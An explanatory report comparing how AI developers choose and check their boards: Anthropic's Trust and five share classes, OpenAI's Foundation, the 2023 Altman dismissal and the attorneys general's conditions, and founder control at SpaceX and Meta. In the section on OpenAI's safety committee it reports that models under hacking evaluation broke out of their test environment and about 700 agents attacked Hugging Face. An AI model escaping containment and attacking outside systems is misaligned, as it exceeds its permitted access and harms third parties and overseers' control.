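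The majority lasted only until May 22, when Kreps stepped down. That left six directors: the two Amodeis, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Yasmin Razavi, whom the stockholders had elected. On either account of the fourth seat, the Trust had chosen three of the six. If the directors had voted according to who chose them, the vote would have been tied and the motion would have failed.

### Five classes of stock

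Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one is for sale. Holders of that class cannot outvote the founders while the founders' special share exists. At most companies, public shareholders could in theory outvote founders who sold down their holdings.

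| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

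Class F is a single share. Its holder can vote on whatever stockholders in general decide, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. If the Class A shares carry 499 million votes between them, the Class F share carries 501 million, or 50.1% of the combined total. If Anthropic then issues enough new shares to double Class A to 998 million votes, Class F rises to 1,002 million, which is still 50.1%. Selling new stock therefore doesn't reduce Class F's share of the vote, as it would reduce the founders' share at an ordinary company with founder shares.

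In an election for one of the three seats, the founders' candidate starts with 501 million votes, and a rival can get at most 499 million, even with the support of every Class A holder. The real margin is wider because the founders also own Class A shares. The holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion for the seven founders, including some stock options.

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* concludes that any four of them control it. Four founders who agree cast the whole 50.1%, and the other three can oppose them only with their own Class A shares. The Amodeis, who both sit on the board, need two more founders to re-elect themselves to any seat that the general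 vote fills. If two members left, three would be a majority. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote on the Class F share.

Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge weakens their personal financial motive to favour profit over safety, although a founder could still want a high share price for the charities' sake. Founders may also keep the votes attached to the shares they donate. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

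Outside investors have less say over the board than they once had. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for investors in its Series C and later rounds to elect, to give them a direct voice. At the listed company, the founders control the general vote, which fills every seat that the Trust does not. Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N shares, which convert to voting Class A shares only when an unrelated buyer acquires them. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

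But an investor can influence a board without voting for anyone on it. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A board counting on that money has a reason to approve the product releases that would meet the targets.

### The committees, and what the Trust can do in a dispute

Anthropic qualifies for the controlled-company exemption from the usual independence rules because of the Trust. It set up the Trust to check its managers, but the exemption benefits them. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and corporate governance committee, which at most listed companies is limited to directors independent of management. She can help choose the candidates for the three general seats and then, as a member of Founder LLC, help elect them. The Trust can still fill its own seats without the committee.

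Anthropic's board also has a lead independent director, Hastings, and a safety and risk committee of Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither committee member manages the company, which is useful if the managers want to release a model early. Their careers were not in AI research, so they will need good technical advice from people who don't report to the managers with the most to gain. The committee can do only what the full board allows.

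Suppose the trustees believe that Dario Amodei is about to release a dangerous model. They cannot forbid the release or, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, dismiss Amodei. They can ask the four Class T directors to act. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace them, and four new directors could outvote the other three, delay the model and appoint a new chief executive. Like any nominees, the new directors would still have to judge for themselves whether the trustees were right. The process might take days or weeks, so the trustees would need to learn of the problem early.

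### What happens when a special class ends

Class F has a sunset clause that ends it once most of the co-founders have gone. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Seven seats would divide into groups of two, two and three.

Staggered terms slow down a takeover of the board. Only one group of directors faces election each year, so a buyer who wins every open seat at one annual meeting gets three at most and has to wait a year for a majority. Companies once widely used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American ones have dropped them this century because they also make directors less responsive to stockholders. Anthropic has long said it worries about AI falling into the wrong hands, and a slow takeover gives the rest of the board time to react.

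The staggered board would matter less at Anthropic as long as the Trust kept its four seats, because a buyer of Class A shares could win only the other three. But it could make the Class T directors more independent of the Trust. Delaware's default rule for staggered boards allows directors to be removed only for cause, and if that rule applied to the Class T directors, the trustees could no longer replace them at will. Anthropic's charter could override the rule, and the prospectus gives the Trust a general power to remove the directors it elects.

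Class T could also end. Under the charter that Stein-Perlman read in 2024, the stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it. The October filing covers both the end of the class and its acquisition by someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. In either case, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit, but those provisions offer little protection because they are so hard to enforce in court. If Class T ended and its seats passed to the general vote, the founders could elect all seven directors, or ordinary stockholders could if Class F had already ended.

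### Can stockholders overrule the Trust?

The 2023 design let a large majority of stockholders change the Trust's rights without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this power as a failsafe and said the required majority would grow as the Trust gained seats, but it did not give the figures.

Stein-Perlman found two routes in the charter. The first required 75% of all general votes, excluding Class T, until November 2025, and 85% after that. The second required separate approval from three groups of stockholders. A majority of each group was enough until November 2025, when the requirement became 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

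Under the later figures, founders holding just over a quarter of the founders' stock could block the route through the three groups, and anyone holding more than 15% of the votes could block the other route. Outside investors could therefore have overruled the Trust on their own only if the founders' share of the votes had fallen to 15% or less.

A change to the charter also needed approval from at least 75% of the directors, which meant four on a board of five or six on a board of seven. Two directors could block a change on a board of either size. Once the Trust had two loyal directors, it could veto changes to the charter through them, and it could replace a director whose loyalty it doubted.

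This seems to conflict with Anthropic's description of a failsafe that works without the trustees. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic was describing the trust agreement, a separate document it had not published. Morley and colleagues, who helped write both documents, say that one harmonised set of procedures covers both. The two accounts are compatible if stockholders could override the trustees only with the directors' help, or if the charter required the board's approval and the trust agreement did not.

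The old formula for overriding the Trust relied partly on preferred investors' votes. It probably could not survive the listing in that form, because all five share classes are common stock. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can still overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees would vote through Class E, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Class E ends when Class F does.

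Even under the old threshold of 85% of the general votes, public shareholders could not have carried out an override without the founders. The founders' Class F share supplies 50.1% of those votes and Class A shares supply the other 49.9%, so the Class A holders would have fallen far short even if they were unanimous. The founders would have needed another 34.9%, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

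### Is the Trust powerless?

In 2024, before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman argued on AI Lab Watch that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust, and that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to do it. They might never have to vote, because trustees who expected to lose their powers if they annoyed investors would avoid annoying them. He also took Anthropic's silence as evidence, reasoning that the company could easily publish a percentage and so probably withheld the figure because it looked bad.

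The charter partly answered this by disclosing a threshold of 85%, a high figure that did not look especially bad. Stein-Perlman called the absence of serious problems a small point in Anthropic's favour, but stressed that he still could not read the trust agreement. He had also feared that stockholders' right to enforce the Trust was a loophole. In a later comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported being told that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules, though he had not confirmed this.

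Morley and colleagues see the override as a protection for stockholders and a reasonable precaution in a new kind of institution. The case for it is strong, because without it a handful of trustees who choose their own successors and have no money at stake could ruin the company, and nobody could stop them as long as they kept to the Trust's terms. Investors could not replace these trustees, so the trustees would not be accountable to them in Fried and Reiter's sense. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, and investors might have offered less, or asked for more control in return, if a mistake in the Trust's design had been permanent.

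That defence fits the listed company less well, because the override does little to protect public shareholders if the founders and employees hold it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus includes a warning that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

Stein-Perlman's worry about pressure on the trustees also still applies, but the pressure would now come from the founders and employees rather than Amazon and Google. Investors who want faster growth cannot now threaten the trustees by themselves, but the founders can if enough employees agree. Employees who have promised their shares to charity may care less than most investors about the share price, and some joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety. But they work for the founders and may find it hard to side with four or five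 trustees they have never met against the people who built the company. The Trust is probably strongest when investors' interests conflict with Anthropic's mission, and weakest when the dispute is about whether the founders have judged that mission correctly.

The Trust's record so far gives little evidence of how it would act in such a dispute. It has elected Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and one other director, renewed its own membership, and advised Anthropic's leaders on AI's risks and effects on society. Its publicly reported uses of formal power are all appointments, not removals, and the founders opposed none of them. This record is consistent both with trustees who agreed with the founders on everything important and with trustees who were afraid to disagree.

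## How is OpenAI's board chosen?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who choose the company's directors have chosen themselves. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who have never publicly opposed that company's founders, the nonprofit's board has opposed its chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

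### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* traces the board's powers to 2016 bylaws, which let a majority of directors add or remove members. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat despite investing billions. According to *Non-profit motives*, the structure was meant to help OpenAI resist investors who wanted quick profits. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

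In November 2023 the board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. Removing Altman as chief executive required a majority of four votes, and Sutskever voted with the three outsiders. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

Fortune (2023) reported that the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, tried to rehire Altman and Brockman, and that the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. More than 700 of about 750 employees threatened to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Sutskever changed sides. JD Supra notes that Altman had also announced a plan to join Microsoft, so the employees could follow him to a rich company. Altman got his job back. D'Angelo was the only one of the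 six directors who kept his seat, though Altman later rejoined the board.

No rule required the directors to give in. Under the bylaws, only they could remove one another, and they could have kept Altman out indefinitely. But if everyone who signed the letter had left, the board would have governed about 50 people, with little prospect of raising the money to replace the rest. Employees can resign and investors can stop paying without a vote, so a board's legal right to decide may mean little when enough of them object. The same limit applies to Anthropic's Trust, whose directors could dismiss Dario Amodei but not stop his colleagues from following him.

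The directors also explained themselves badly, and later accounts suggest that they had more reasons than they gave. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of dishonesty, and that much of its evidence came from Murati. The board was therefore judging its chief executive largely on what his own deputies chose to pass on. It published none of this while it might still have swayed employees, so it's hard to know whether a better-prepared board would have lost too.

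OpenAI has since changed the rule for dismissing a chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk at the 2026 trial. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, but bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. The company now has eight of these, so six must agree and any three can block a dismissal. Although this makes dismissing Altman harder with the present board, the same rule would have made it easier in 2023, when all three non-employee directors wanted him gone and two votes would have been enough.

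### The October 2025 restructuring

In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. That December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run independently of the nonprofit, which would have become a charity with a minority stake and no special power over the board.

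The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge this plan because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on October 28.

The Foundation's Class N stock gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. (Anthropic's Class N is a different, non-voting stock.) The Foundation can replace a director at any time. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell the business, issue more Class N shares or, with an exception for some acquisitions, create other stock whose holders can vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

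This gives the Foundation more power over board appointments than Anthropic's Trust, which fills only four of seven seats. But unlike the Trust, the Foundation has a large financial interest in the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation began with 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It also got a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

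Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former employees and advocates, campaigned against the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation would spend the money from the warrant on charity, which weakens the objection, but a director who hopes to fund cures for diseases would still have a good reason to want a high share price.

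### Can other stockholders remove a director?

OpenAI's charter lets stockholders other than the Foundation remove a director against the Foundation's wishes by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Under Delaware's default rule, only the Foundation could remove a director without cause.

Shareholders would find it hard to remove a director whom the Foundation supports. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The charter's wording might mean that removal takes two-thirds of all the shares or two-thirds of those outside the Foundation, though a footnote by Not For Private Gain suggests that the Foundation's shares count. If Microsoft refused to join them, the other investors would fall short under either reading.

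| Shares that count | Needed for removal | Available without Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 66.7 of 100 | 47 |
| All except the Foundation's | 49.3 of 74 | 47 |

The removal fails on either reading, so on these figures Microsoft alone could block it. To carry a removal, Microsoft would need support from holders of about 40 of the other 47 points if all the shares count, or just over 22 if the Foundation's shares don't.

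New investment may since have weakened Microsoft's block. Business Standard reports that SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, and puts the Foundation's share at about a quarter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, plus rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion. These values don't show the current percentages, because a stake can gain value even as new shares dilute it.

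The effect of dilution depends on whether the wording includes the Foundation's shares. If it doesn't, Microsoft would lose its ability to block a removal once OpenAI had issued seven new voting shares for every 100 that existed in October 2025. If it does, OpenAI would have to issue 59. Both figures assume that Microsoft and the Foundation acquire none of the new shares and that every new holder votes for removal.

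Even a successful vote to remove a director would achieve little, because the Foundation fills the empty seat. The company's board has nine members, so the other stockholders could remove three in a year, and the Foundation could appoint three people with the same views the next day. Not For Private Gain warns that stockholders could use the right against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. A director who expected a removal campaign might become more cautious, but the other stockholders still couldn't choose the replacement.

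### What the attorneys general required

Both attorneys general attached conditions to their agreement not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. The California Attorney General (2025) set out its conditions in a memorandum that neither side can end without the other's consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same commitments. These agreements let both attorneys general enforce OpenAI's mission, a form of public enforcement that Anthropic's mission lacks.

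A majority of the company's directors must be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, and the board must find that they have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Only they may sit on the committees for audit, pay and nominations. If OpenAI lists its shares, it could presumably claim the exchanges' controlled-company exemption, since the Foundation elects the whole board, but the memorandum would still require it to follow these rules.

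The condition mainly secures independence from management. It does not mention independence from the Foundation, and the board judges its own members' outside interests. OpenAI counts every director except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain (2026), reviewing the first ten months, accepts that Altman is the only manager on the board but argues that most members have business ties that could affect their judgment.

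Instead of the usual balancing of interests, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, and bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests. When a safety team asks for a delay, Anthropic's directors may weigh the lost sales against the risk, but OpenAI's directors may not.

The rule restricts only the reasons for a decision, so a director could still vote for an early release in the sincere belief that the model would benefit humanity, or that a more reckless developer would otherwise take the lead. The wording of the mission therefore matters, and the version OpenAI reported to the tax authorities for 2024 no longer contained the word "safely", as Business Standard noted. OpenAI has also never published which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly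 covering lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The chair cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. A September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published sets out the committee's detailed powers.

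The attorneys general also wanted somewhat less overlap between the two boards. At first, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a company director. The Foundation had to have at least two such directors within a year.

### Three appointments and a deadline

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY, would join both boards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that Vince would chair the audit committee. This partly addresses a complaint in Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public confirmation that the required committees existed.

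Both men run companies that buy enough from OpenAI to be profiled on its website. Such a tie doesn't necessarily disqualify a director under the stock exchanges' tests. For example, an executive at a bank with $10 billion in revenue could pass the NYSE's automatic test for business payments as long as the bank paid OpenAI no more than $200 million a year. A customer may also want things a stockholder doesn't, such as lower prices, but customers do tend to want new models soon.

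After the two appointments, nine of the Foundation's ten directors sat on the company's board, up from seven of eight. On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, to its own board and the safety committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The Foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also works for the US government's AI standards centre, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI.

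Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment clearly met Delaware's requirement for two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. California's wording is less clear, because its memorandum called for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025. OpenAI's account of its structure supports that reading, since it said a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. But Christiano was a current director by the deadline, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by a campaign critical of OpenAI, accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

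The choice of a newcomer affected the overlap between the boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on the company's board. If OpenAI had instead moved one of its original directors off the company's board and appointed nobody else, six of the Foundation's eight directors would have served on both.

### One board in two rooms

OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together and avoids "fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, since two separate boards could disagree about who should run the company or how quickly it should grow, and managers might play one against the other. Foundation directors who also serve on the company's board can see its plans, budgets and problems early enough to act on them. The 2023 board had formal authority over everything but learned about some important things late. OpenAI's *Built to benefit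 everyone* describes the result as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

The directors who sit on both boards would have to discipline themselves. If the company's nine directors approved a rushed release and the Foundation's board met to decide whether to replace them, those same nine people would fill nine of its eleven seats. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, told Obsolete in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that the near-identical boards significantly undermine the Foundation's power to hire and fire.

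Each of the nine owes duties to both organisations. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training on these duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. Training might help a director notice a conflict, but it doesn't settle how to vote when the Foundation's mission favours delay and the company's stockholders would gain from a launch. For safety decisions, the charter already requires directors to put the mission first.

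Directors' financial interests in other companies also complicate their independence. *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing on documents from the Musk trial, reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreement, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners. A director who has no job at OpenAI can therefore still profit from its spending, though these interests don't show that OpenAI made a bad deal with either company.

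Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers could protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. Only the directors can fill board seats, and they can reappoint themselves. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid by Musk. This might serve the mission well, but it would also suit directors who just wanted to keep their jobs.

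The two directors who serve only the Foundation, Kolter and Christiano, can matter when the others disagree. Suppose four of the company's eight outside directors want to dismiss Altman, which requires six votes on the company's board. If Kolter and Christiano agree with them, the six are a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors. Assuming the Foundation's board still decides by simple majority, they could replace the company directors who refused. Kolter and Christiano couldn't do this without four allies, who may be hard to find if Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* is right that the original directors largely defer to Altman.

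Separate boards would have drawbacks too, and older companies controlled by foundations offer some evidence of how such boards fare. But the arrangement for Kolter and Christiano already addresses the worry that separate directors would lack information about the company. Both can observe the company's board without owing duties to its stockholders, and the Foundation could extend this arrangement to more of its directors. To give such directors a majority on its own board of eleven, the Foundation would need to move four of the nine who sit on both boards off the company's board.

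### Has the safety committee used its powers?

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its questions had held up a release in many other cases, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence of a working check than anything yet public about Anthropic's Trust. But Kolter did not disclose which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped something dangerous or asked for another week of tests that managers were happy to run.

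A more severe test came that summer, when OpenAI's models broke out of the closed environment where the company was evaluating their hacking skills. About 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's review, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluations on June 27 but advised that the company didn't have to stop them. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later. It didn't realise that its own models were behind the attack until a week afterwards.

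Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings, and it may not have. A committee that reviews models before release can easily miss what happens during internal testing, and this one's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the company must provide the help the Foundation reasonably needs. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The company does do the research, but the attorneys general kept the committee at the Foundation so that someone other than the company would have the final say.

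The review's verdicts on the main conditions were mixed. They predate Christiano's appointment.

| Condition | Not For Private Gain's verdict, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Compliant |
| Directors judge safety on the mission alone | Potentially noncompliant |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
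| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant |
| A second director serves only the Foundation | To be determined |

The coalition opposed the restructuring from the start, and the word "potentially" qualifies these verdicts. The Hugging Face attack shows that OpenAI misjudged a risk, but not that any director put profit ahead of the mission. A board made up entirely of safety researchers might have missed the same warnings. OpenAI has adopted new safeguards and slowed some training, and it has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the Foundation said that its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. California's attorney general is also investigating the attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. That investigation may establish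 what the directors knew.

A stock market listing could lead OpenAI to reconsider who chooses its directors. In *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, Wehner (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but had not decided when to list. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's powers would survive a listing. Under the memorandum, the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its right to appoint directors. The attorney general could go to court, but the memorandum provides no veto, so the Foundation's board would decide, and the company's own directors hold nine of that board's eleven votes.

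## How independent are boards where founders or commercial investors hold the power?

Elon Musk can elect every director of SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg can elect every director of Meta. Neither company has a trust or foundation that can choose directors. Most of the directors are independent of management under stock exchange rules, but they keep their seats only as long as the chief executive they oversee wants them to. Other AI developers rely on a large commercial investor for money or computing power, and that investor can influence the board without having a vote on it.

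### SpaceX

SpaceX, which makes rockets and satellites, became an AI developer in February 2026 when it bought xAI, the company behind the Grok models. It listed on Nasdaq in June. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus it amended shortly before the listing, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. The public bought Class A shares. After the listing, Elon Musk held about 92% of the Class B shares and 82.4% of all votes. He owned 42% of the equity, according to Fortune (2026).

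The Class B holders also have a separate right to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. On a board of eight, 51% is 4.08, so they elect five. All voting shareholders together elect the other three, and Musk's 82.4% decides those elections too.

The Class B holders' separate right to elect five directors would start to matter if Musk sold most of his shares. Each Class B share has ten times the votes of a Class A share, so the Class B holders win the general vote as long as they own more than one-eleventh of the company. Below that, they could lose the three general seats, but they would keep the other five as long as a single Class B share existed.

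Unlike most boards, SpaceX's also can't dismiss its chief executive. Only a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Pension fund officials quoted by Fortune point out that he can lose his job only by voting against himself. If the seven other directors all thought Musk was about to release a dangerous version of Grok, they could vote to stop the release, but they couldn't dismiss him, and he could replace them. OpenAI's directors were able to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, although he later returned to the job.

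SpaceX classes five of its eight directors as independent. The other three are Musk, company president Gwynne Shotwell, and investor Antonio Gracias. The six directors who don't work for SpaceX have all known Musk or his companies for a long time.

| Director | Classed as independent? | Ties to Musk or his companies |
|---|---|---|
| Antonio Gracias | No | Runs Valor, which leases equipment to xAI; former Tesla director; on the boards of Musk's Neuralink and The Boring Company |
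| Ira Ehrenpreis | Yes | Tesla director |
| Steve Jurvetson | Yes | Tesla director from 2009 to 2020 |
| Luke Nosek | Yes | Former PayPal executive; SpaceX director since 2008 |
| Randy Glein | Yes | Runs a fund that invested in SpaceX; observed its board from 2009 |
| Roelof Botha | Yes | Musk hired him at PayPal in 2000 |

Botha joined SpaceX's board days after the company listed. TechCentral's *Prominent South African investor joins the board of SpaceX* (2026) reports that he used to run Sequoia, which owns 1.5% of SpaceX. Nasdaq's automatic tests of independence cover few such ties. Tesla, Musk's car company, is neither SpaceX's parent nor its subsidiary, so a seat on Tesla's board doesn't automatically stop a SpaceX director from counting as independent.

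Directors with long ties to a company can still be useful. Someone who has watched SpaceX since 2009 probably understands it better than someone from an unrelated industry would, and an investor with a lot of money in the company has good reason to object if Musk wastes it. SpaceX also did not pay its outside directors for board service in 2025, so they did not depend on it for fees. But several of them have built their careers partly on backing Musk and may want to invest in his future ventures.

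Gracias has the clearest financial conflict. His firm, Valor, has three agreements to lease computing and related equipment to an xAI subsidiary, which will pay about $20.2 billion over the life of the leases. The subsidiary paid $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. Gracias still sits with Ehrenpreis and Nosek on the committee that recommends new directors and reviews executives' pay. SpaceX can put him there because it uses the controlled-company exemption. The exemption would also allow SpaceX to go without a majority of independent directors, but it doesn't currently need that part.

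The charter also frees Musk and certain directors from any duty not to compete with SpaceX, according to a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The council, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objects that the company is giving up business opportunities it might otherwise claim while continuing to deal extensively with Musk's other companies. In 2025 xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla.

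The board now faces a much larger conflicted decision, because SpaceX and Tesla are discussing a merger and Musk runs both. If he owns 42% of SpaceX and about 20% of Tesla, terms that shift $10 billion of value from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's would cost him about $2 billion on his Tesla shares and gain him $4.2 billion on his SpaceX shares. Tesla's public shareholders therefore have more to fear from his influence than SpaceX's do, at least on price.

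Musk has recused himself, and SpaceX and Tesla have each formed a committee of independent directors to negotiate a possible merger. Singh, in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, names Botha and Glein for SpaceX and three directors for Tesla. Botha and Glein both hold general seats, but Musk's votes decide who fills those seats. International Business Times UK's *Musk Says Tesla and SpaceX Have Merger Committees* reports that Tesla needs approval from a majority of all its shares. This is harder to get than a majority of the votes cast, but it isn't a separate vote of shareholders with no tie to Musk.

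SpaceX shareholders who disliked a board decision would struggle to sue. The company moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest don't govern its directors. Under its bylaws, a shareholder needs 3% of the stock to sue on the company's behalf. That stake was worth about $63 billion at the $2.1 trillion valuation TechCentral reported. The bylaws also bar class actions and send disputes to a Texas business court or, failing that, to arbitration.

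### Meta

Meta's board is far more independent than SpaceX's by the exchanges' measure. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 12 board candidates and classes all except Zuckerberg as independent. Only independent directors sit on the committee that handles pay and nominations. Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, so Meta qualifies as a controlled company. With this board, however, it does not need the main exemptions that controlled companies can use.

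Zuckerberg's votes still decide who sits on Meta's board. A proposal at the May 2026 annual meeting asked the company to move to one vote per share, perhaps over seven years. Meta (2026) counted 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares at the meeting. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they had 3.42 billion votes. Even if every Class A holder had supported the proposal, the Class B holders could have defeated it by nearly two to one with 16% of the shares present. The same vote weights apply when shareholders elect directors.

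Some of Meta's directors have ties that aren't apparent from the label "independent". Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has been on the board since 2008. Patrick Collison of Stripe, Andrew Houston of Dropbox and Tony Xu of DoorDash each run a company they helped found, so they may be sympathetic to a founder who wants to be left alone. Dina Powell McCormick left the board to join Meta's management, where she helps lead work on computing infrastructure. A director who hoped for a similar job would have a reason to stay on good terms with Zuckerberg, although most of Meta's directors already have demanding jobs elsewhere.

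Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, which SpaceX's directors can't do to Musk. But Zuckerberg could then use his votes to replace the directors and get his job back, so in practice dismissal may mainly embarrass him and keep him out of the job for a while.

### Is founder control good for an AI developer?

Meta's board defends the share structure by saying it lets directors and managers focus on the long term. This is a serious argument in AI, where a company may spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres years before it knows whether they will be profitable. Without such a structure, directors might reject that spending for fear that shareholders who wanted higher profits next quarter would vote them out.

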